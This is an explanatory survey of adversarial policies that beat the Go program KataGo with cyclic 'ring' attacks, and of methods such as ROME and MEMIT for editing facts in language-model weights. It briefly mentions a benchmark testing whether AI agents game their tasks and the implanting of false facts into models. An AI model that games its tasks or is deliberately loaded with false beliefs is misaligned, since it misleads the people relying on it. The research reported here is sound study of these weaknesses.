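Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone away from the edge has four liberties, and a row of three has eight. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

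Players normally can't place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. This rule makes some groups permanently safe, or alive. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. White can fill every liberty outside the group, but a white stone on either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black still has the other eye. If the group had only one eye, White could fill the outside liberties first and the eye last, capturing the group. Players call a group dead if it can't avoid capture, even while it is still on the board.

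The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives some extra points for moving second. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. A mistake about whether a large group is alive can easily decide a game, since capturing the group may be worth dozens of points.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo using only legal moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary had no access to KataGo's weights. They changed AlphaZero's training method in two ways.

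- The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would not simply imitate KataGo.
- When the adversary's search looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network.

The second change lets the search find traps. Suppose a good player would avoid a certain trap, but KataGo's network falls into it 90% of the time. An ordinary search gives the move that sets the trap a low value because it scores the move against a good reply. The adversary's search usually follows the network's bad reply, so it gives the move a high value.

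The adversary started with random weights, so it would have learned little from playing full-strength KataGo. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. Later they also let KataGo search more before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but the rules used in these games leave them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them. KataGo had trained under these same rules. When it passed, the adversary passed too and won. After its last move in such games, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one pass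 away from losing by 86.

This pass attack stopped working when KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The researchers also blocked it with a hand-written rule against passing too early, then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new adversary found a much stronger method, the cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

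The cyclic attack also works without the patch. The table shows results against the unpatched KataGo, with the adversary searching 600 positions per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

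More search helps. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But the adversary that trained against more search learned to set traps that take longer to close. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

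### Novices beat the adversary, and people copy it

The adversary is a poor Go player. On the online server KGS, it played over 2,300 games against the public and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the adversary would need a rating above KataGo's but below the ratings of novices who have no chance against KataGo.

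People can learn the attack from the adversary's games. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more leading programs.

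These wins show that the attack relies on an idea people can understand and apply in new positions, rather than on an exact sequence of moves or an obscure pattern of stones. We can therefore ask which wrong idea about groups KataGo has learned.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an answer in an online discussion of the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer computes the activations at a point from those at that point and its immediate neighbours, and information crosses the board one step per layer. Wu suggested that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone.

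This method works for a row of three stones. The left stone has three liberties of its own and passes on a total of 3. The middle stone adds its two to make 5, and the right stone adds its three to make 8, which is the correct answer. The method also works for a group with branches.

In a ring, the running total of liberties can go all the way round and start again, counting the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has only four liberties, each touching one stone. A total passed clockwise from stone to stone reaches 4 after 20 steps and 8 after 40, because it includes no record of where the count began. A group close to capture then appears to have plenty of liberties.

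To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of the stones it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. The training data also provides little reward for doing this. The developer estimates that fewer than one in 1,000 natural games contain a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers can recognise them directly.

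The best evidence for part of this explanation is that KataGo's error disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring but leave the inner group surrounded. Someone in the discussion objected that KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. The developer replied that this supports the explanation, since KataGo fails only when there is a large ring.

These edits show that rings cause the error, but not that double counting is the reason. The developer was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation and had no direct confirmation. Wang and colleagues report that a hand-written routine already supplies liberty counts to KataGo's network as part of its input. The network may therefore not need to count a group's current liberties, and any double counting may instead affect a related estimate, such as how safe the group is.

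### Activations that respond to rings

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. This change alters the score by at most one point and does not affect any group's status or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

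The clearest difference in activations was in layer 26, which has 256 channels, each with one activation for every point on the board. In two or three of these channels, the activations changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. They showed no unusual change in a control position whose ring was already broken.

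The study is good evidence that the network responds to rings as such, and it narrows down where to look for the error. But the trained and untrained networks already differed noticeably several layers earlier, so layer 26 may only pass on an error that began elsewhere. The researchers did not change these activations to see whether KataGo would then save its ring, or decode any count of liberties. To test the hypothesis directly, someone would have to find the network's estimate of a group's safety, check that it is too high for rings, and lower it to see whether KataGo defends.

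### Three defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against networks that used even a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

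*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer KataGo networks and two other defences. Its table of results includes several levels of search, and the KataGo networks are superhuman at all of them. A dash means the figure is not part of this comparison.

| Network attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
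| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Final adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attack | 2.5% | – | – |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | – | – | 78% |

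In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently in order to take one back. But taking it back would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids. The attack quickly loses its effect when KataGo searches more.

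KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training data. By May 2024 the gift attack no longer won any games at 512 visits, and the win rate of the December cyclic attack at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won with a larger, longer ring.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training the program against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved program. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in most games when it used some search, but it still lost to new ones. Training the program took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the adversaries took 5,114. Defending against a known attack therefore takes fairly little compute, and the compute needed to find new attacks limits how many the program can learn from.

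In 2026 the KataGo project was still training new networks with computing time from volunteers, and researchers were still using the program. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their tasks, uses KataGo as an opponent, with a network of the same design as those from December 2023 and May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that the project began releasing in May 2024, so their results don't show whether KataGo's strongest current version is still vulnerable.

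### A network without convolutions

The third defence also tests part of the liberty-counting hypothesis. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can pass information between any two of them in one layer. If the error came only from passing information between neighbours, this network should not make that error.

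The transformer was trained entirely on its own games, so it could not have copied the error from KataGo. At 32,768 visits it played nearly as well as the best human players, and with more search it won two of three games against professionals. But even the original adversary beat it occasionally, and an adapted one won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Adapting the adversary took less computation than training the transformer, but the adversary's total training, including the original's, took over four times as much.

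The transformer also misjudged a ring on a board of only 11 × 11 points. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program judged the original position correctly too.

The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional design. A convolutional network or a transformer might learn a simpler method because its training includes few rings on which that method fails. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. They can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness, and they cite a study of a network combining both designs that was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

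### Average strength and the worst case

Let s(o) be a program's expected score against an opponent o, from 0 to 1. A rating summarises s(o) over the opponents the program happens to meet. Its worst-case score is

min s(o)

over all possible opponents. The 973 wins in 1,000 games put KataGo's worst-case score at 4,096 visits at about 0.03 or less. As with soundness, failed attacks would not have established a lower limit.

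KataGo's low worst-case score matters here because the opponent that beats it is weak. A low score alone would not be surprising, since a perfect player would also beat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore define a "human-robust" program as one that makes no losing mistakes that an ordinary competent person would consistently avoid. None of the programs they tested meets this standard. In every cyclic attack among their examples, a person could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

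Improving a program's average strength doesn't necessarily improve its worst-case performance. As the transformer trained, it became stronger in ordinary games but more vulnerable to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues found something similar with an early version of KataGo, which often escaped an attack that beat later versions. The early version probably didn't detect the danger, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

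Small error rates also add up over a game, as they did with the chess networks' illegal moves. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black wins by following one rule: whenever White plays in one of the two gaps between neighbouring black groups, play in the other. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. They suspect this is because a single wrong reply at any point in a long game is enough to lose.

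### Whether a defeat shows missing knowledge

KataGo's judgement of whether a group is alive depends on the group's shape, even though the rule for capturing a group doesn't, so KataGo hasn't learned the general concept of a living group. Training on some rings protected it against those attacks but not against rings with a different size or a different group inside. These repeated failures are stronger evidence that it lacks the concept than the original defeat, which might have come from a single gap.

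KataGo can lose to the cyclic attack and still know a lot about Go. Without any search, the version that lost every game to the attack plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. It judges most groups correctly, and the adversary that beats it knows far less about ordinary play. But some of KataGo's knowledge comes from outside its weights. Go networks had trouble with ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn to read, until KataGo's developers added a hand-written program that reads them.

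KataGo misjudges the position as well as choosing bad moves, since it usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. An earlier layer might still compute the ring's correct status and later layers then discard it, as happened with some sacrifices in the Leela chess network. Nobody has tested whether this happens in KataGo.

People have blind spots too, but no one has searched for them the way the adversary searched for KataGo's. The adversary could query KataGo's network as often as it needed, and the network's weights didn't change between games. In the online discussion of the attack, one participant argued that millions of queries to a simulated chess champion might also reveal a way to win. Another expected that only a very strong player could use any weakness found this way. Neither claim has been tested, so the existence of an exploit isn't enough on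 its own to compare KataGo with people.

There is better evidence that people and KataGo learn different things from an attack. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who can beat one of their cyclic attacks could almost certainly beat them all. After more than a year of training on ring positions, KataGo still lost 56% of its games to the larger ring, even with 65,536 visits per move.

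## Editing facts in the weights of language models

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so a network can work out the position from its input. But the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" doesn't contain the word "Seattle", so when a language model completes it correctly, the answer must come from the weights. In that sense the weights hold facts, but it is much less clear whether they hold each fact in a form and a place that a researcher could find and change. Philosophers were already arguing about this in 1990, using networks small enough to print on a page.

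### Two small networks from 1990

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", were true or false. The network had 16 inputs, four middle neurons and one output. The first eight inputs encoded the animal and the last eight the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly judged "Cats have legs" true and "Cats have scales" false, although neither sentence was in its training data.

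A network of this shape has only 68 weights, plus five constants that it adds to its neurons' totals. Many of these numbers affect the judgement of any one sentence, and none is specific to "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and the researchers could not match any one difference to the added sentence.

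Everyday psychology, by contrast, treats beliefs as separate items. Someone can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. A detective may know two facts that each prove the butler lied, that the hotel was closed and that the train wasn't running, yet rely on only one of them. Ramsey and colleagues argued that for their networks it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence contributed to an answer while another did not. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs as people ordinarily think of them do not exist. They left open whether it does.

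The comparison of the two networks is weak evidence. Many settings of the weights give the same outputs, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences, starting from different random weights, would probably differ widely too. A better test would be to add one sentence to a trained network and see how little else has to change.

The argument also assumes that a fact without its own part of the network can't be a separate cause. Egan (1995) rejects this assumption in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. The gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct effect on the body, even though the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a small network as a counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. According to Egan, a researcher can add or delete a single representation in this network, even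 though that representation is spread over the network.

Two numbers are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose a system stores two yes-or-no facts, a and b, each as 1 or 0, in the numbers

x = a + b and y = a − b

Neither x nor y holds a by itself, but adding 1 to both changes a from 0 to 1 and leaves b unchanged. (x + y)/2 equals a whatever b is, so a program can read a from both numbers without b affecting the result. Anyone who wants to edit a network needs only a pattern of change like this, although one could object that a and b are not truly distributed if each has its own pattern.

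Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden encoding of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one. Researchers who edit language models have in effect been looking for such an encoding.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

The neurons of a transformer are in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention heads. Leaving out some rescaling, a feed-forward layer computes

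output = W₂ σ(W₁x)

where x is the layer's input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and σ is a non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that such a layer works like a memory of keys and values. The weights into a neuron are its key, a pattern that activates the neuron, and the weights out of it are its value, which the neuron then adds to the running total. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the keys Geva's group found were fairly shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a".

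In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues went further, arguing that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on only two to five "knowledge neurons". To find these, they scored each neuron by how much the probability of the right answer rose as they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value. When they set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely and other words were largely unaffected.

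A second version of the idea treats the layer as a whole. The key is the entire pattern of neuron activations, and W₂ turns it into a value. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer has only as many keys as neurons in the first version, but infinitely many in the second. The best-known editing method uses the second version.

### Finding a fact by causal tracing

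In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
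3. Repeat the noisy run many times. Each time, restore the activations at one token and one layer to their recorded values, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring only their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

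The effect was also strong in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

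Tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix, to test whether the facts are in the weights of these layers. For example, ROME makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris as follows.

1. It finds the key k by averaging the activations inside one feed-forward layer at the last token of "Space Needle", with 50 short random texts placed before the name.
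2. It finds the value v by gradient descent. This is an output of the layer that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris", while changing its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. It replaces the layer's second matrix, W, with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the desired output and the current one, and C, estimated from Wikipedia, measures how the keys for other text overlap. The formula guarantees that W′k = v. The change has rank one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

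A layer that stores two facts can illustrate what C does. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for the Eiffel Tower is (0.6, 0.8), and the layer represents Seattle as (1, 0) and Paris as (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) maps each key to the right city. To change the Space Needle's city from Seattle to Paris, an edit must add (−1, 1) to the layer's output for the Space Needle's key.

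Because the keys overlap, an update that used k alone would also shift the Eiffel Tower's value by (−0.6, 0.6). With these two keys, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75), and its product with the Eiffel Tower's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the update leaves that value unchanged. The new matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), gives (0, 1), or Paris, for both landmarks. The edit changes all four weights but only one of the two facts. In a real layer many more keys overlap, so the formula keeps the side effects small but does not remove them.

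Meng and colleagues tested ROME with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL and for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The first two columns of results show how often the false answer was more probable than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects, which an edit should not affect.

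| Model and method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The edits also affected longer generated texts. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

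A small, calculated change to one matrix can add a fact that carries over to new wordings. This is good evidence that the layer can serve as a memory, but it doesn't show that the old fact was there, because a matrix may be able to take a new fact without having stored the old one. The method relies on the observation that any linear transformation can act as a memory of keys and values, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to several matrices in a model of a different design.

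### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J got right. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Some seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

They then edited each fact at several layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in the layers that tracing picks out. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

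These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One would expect a fact's location to matter most for erasing it, so this is a serious problem for using tracing to guide editing.

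The researchers think tracing still shows which activations carry a fact during recall, whereas editing shows where one can intervene to change the answer. They explain the mismatch by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer could then override what other layers contribute.

Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store a given fact equally well. They cited evidence that swapping a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so they find their own explanation surprising. Their experiments covered two fairly small models and short English statements, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

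Tracing may not give one location per fact. Benz and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL's association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris traced to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt. They chose a few examples to demonstrate a software tool, so it isn't clear how common such shifts are.

### Editing grammar by the same means

Niu and colleagues asked whether the neurons that researchers had identified hold knowledge at all. They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, using sentences in which "this" and "that" require a singular noun and "these" and "those" a plural one. In BERT, an older language model from Google, the search found the same neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. It found another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The search found grammar in as few neurons as it had found facts, and in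 the same upper layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can also modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words often appear together as well as the grammatical rule. The change rarely altered the model's choice. In the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

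Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made a lawyer the person to see for a toothache, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of such cases, ROME nearly always changed the edited statement but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

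An earlier evaluation found the same weakness when it tested facts that follow from an edit. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also change the city where that person studied. Edits carried over to about 90% of rewordings but only about 50% of questions about facts that follow from the edit.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Their results on grammar aren't enough to support this. Grammar is also something people know, and a model might store grammatical and factual knowledge the same way. The small effect of switching off one neuron doesn't show that the network lacks the grammatical rule, since other neurons may also encode it.

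The failures with synonyms and reversed statements are more informative, because a person who learned that Rome had become Canada's capital would accept both. But these are failures of the edited fact, and the unedited model may link Canada and Ottawa in both directions because both appeared in its training data, with each direction stored separately. Meng and colleagues suspected that the directions are stored separately, because changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse took two edits.

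### The old fact survives the edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old answer can usually be recovered from a model after an edit, which should not be possible if the edit overwrote the fact. They studied ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. In one example, an edit makes a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium.

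The researchers looked for a single mask that would undo many different edits. A mask is a list of positions in the edited matrix whose weights are set to zero, while the other weights keep their edited values. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits so that it would make the old answers more probable than the new ones, set few weights to zero, and keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The table shows the mask's results on edits that were not used in training.

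| Method and model | Weights removed from one edited layer | Old answer more probable than new | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases.

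The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't itself supply the right answer for a subject that wasn't in its training data. Some answers recur in the data, so a mask that made common answers more likely might reverse a few edits by chance. But this would hardly restore the original top prediction in 60% to 78% of cases, so the old facts must still be in the weights.

Holmov and colleagues think the edits work by outweighing the old answer. The original GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of 0.045, and after ROME edits it gave the false ones 0.87. The contribution to the answer at the edited layer was 35 times its usual size. Attention heads in later layers then picked up this signal, while the later feed-forward layers changed little. The mask removed most of the excess attention. The pattern was similar in LLaMA-3.2, but the amplification at the edited layer was modest.

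When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that editing requires the masked weights. Since more than a third of the edits still succeeded, it is safer to say that most edits depend on these weights.

Other evidence suggests that models process an inserted fact differently from one learned in training. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. They then read the most likely next word from every layer, much as other researchers did with the Leela chess network. Before the edit, "South", for South Africa, became the top prediction at layer 42, while after it "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. An edit can also be detectable in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of ROME's change can help identify the edited layer.

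*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an ICLR blog post, argues more generally that forgetting in neural networks resembles suppression, not deletion. The mask is good evidence of this for ROME and MEMIT. Other methods may differ, and researchers have often implanted false facts more deeply by training a model further on many generated documents that treat them as true.

### Edits in large numbers, and room for facts

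Despite the sceptical results, there is still evidence that edits carry over to new wordings. With a newer method, AlphaEdit, they do so even after thousands of edits to one model. AlphaEdit only allows changes to a matrix that preserve its outputs for a sample of other facts. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to each of three models. The models then favoured the new answer for between 93% and 96% of the reworded prompts in CounterFact. A model that had merely memorised the edited sentences would not have done so well.

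The edits had side effects, however. In one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so protecting a sample of facts didn't protect all similar ones. Performance held for up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and changed which requests they refused.

Other research measures how many facts a network can store, rather than where it stores them. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on biographies of invented people. They had drawn the details at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. They estimated that a model can store about two bits per parameter if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if each appears 100 times.

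By this estimate, GPT-2 XL can store about 3 billion bits. CounterFact has 749 different answers, and picking out one of them takes log₂ 749, or about 9.5 bits. The model could therefore store roughly 300 million such facts, if we ignore the space it needs for the names of the subjects and for everything else it has learned.

These estimates support the claim that weights hold facts in a quite literal sense, since the details of an invented person's life can't be guessed from general patterns. They also count against the idea that each fact has its own neurons. A neuron in GPT-2 XL has 3,200 weights, which at two bits each could hold more than 600 answers from CounterFact. A network near capacity can't reserve two to five neurons for one fact, so each neuron has to contribute to many. Models trained on ordinary text may be well below capacity, but giving each fact its own neurons would still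 waste most of what those neurons could store.

### What it means for a fact to be stored

A fact may have no single location in a network for two reasons. It may be spread across many weights that each contribute a little, with none enough alone, so that damage to any part of it makes the fact harder to recall. Or the network may hold several copies of the fact, each sufficient for recall, so that losing one may have no visible effect.

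The networks of Ramsey and colleagues, which had four middle neurons for sixteen sentences, probably spread each fact across those neurons. Large language models also seem to have copies of facts or alternative routes to them. Holmov and colleagues cite experiments in which later layers partly made up for a layer that researchers had removed. Copies would also explain why an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds no sign of the fact, and why the old answer returns once the edit's strong signal is gone. But nobody has shown this directly by finding all the copies of a fact and removing them.

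We can therefore reasonably say that a model stores a fact if its weights supply the answer across different wordings, whether or not the fact has one location. Ramsey and colleagues would call this a mere disposition to give the right answer, too weak to count as a belief. But this criterion does separate a stored fact from a memorised sentence. The claim that a fact has one location is a further one, the last of the four that people make about stored knowledge. ROME's edits disturb fairly little else, but they don't establish this claim because they don't remove the old fact.

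How far a change should spread depends on what kind of thing a language model is. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask whether models are more like agents, which try to keep their beliefs consistent, or databases, which hold whatever people put into them. Changing the capital of Canada and nothing else is correct in a database, but in an agent the change should also affect what it believes about Rome. The tests with synonyms and reversed statements assume that a model is closer to an agent.

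*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like, including coherence with related states and use in producing the model's behaviour. Edited facts affect behaviour but often do not cohere with related facts. This is a reason to deny that the edits implant beliefs, but it does not show how well the facts a model learns in ordinary training cohere.

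Editing can't easily settle that question, because the researcher chooses a fact first and then forces a new answer into weights that are also used for many other facts. Parameter decomposition instead splits the existing weights into simple parts before anyone decides what those parts are for.

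## Taking the weights apart directly

Most methods for studying a trained network describe its activations. A transcoder is a second network that imitates one layer of the first, with many more neurons, only a few of which are active at once. Its neurons are often easier to describe than the original ones. A researcher might use them to find that a pattern for female names leads to a pattern for the word "her". But a transcoder has its own weights and a different design, so it doesn't show which of the original weights turned one pattern into the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the AI company Goodfire, notes that this makes it hard for researchers to tell which weights to change to alter a behaviour, or to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

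Parameter decomposition works on the network's own weights instead of using a substitute network. It rewrites them as a sum of simple parts and looks for a split in which any one input needs only a few of those parts. If such a split exists, a researcher can point to particular parts and say what each contributes.

### Splitting a matrix in two

The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix, written uvᵀ. Given an input x, it computes the number v · x and outputs u multiplied by that number. So v determines what the part reads and u what it writes.

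Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and its inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). One way to split W is into these two parts:

- A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 2).
- B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1).

For the input (1, 1), W gives (4, 4), which comes entirely from A because B gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), W gives (2, −2), which comes entirely from B.

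One could also split W by columns, into C with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and D with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). These are also rank-one matrices that add up to W. But both contribute to the output for the input (1, 1), since C adds (3, 1) and D adds (1, 3). If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, C and D would be the better split. The best split therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

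### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four requirements for a good split.

1. The parts add up to the original weights. An extra part holds any remainder, and training keeps it small.
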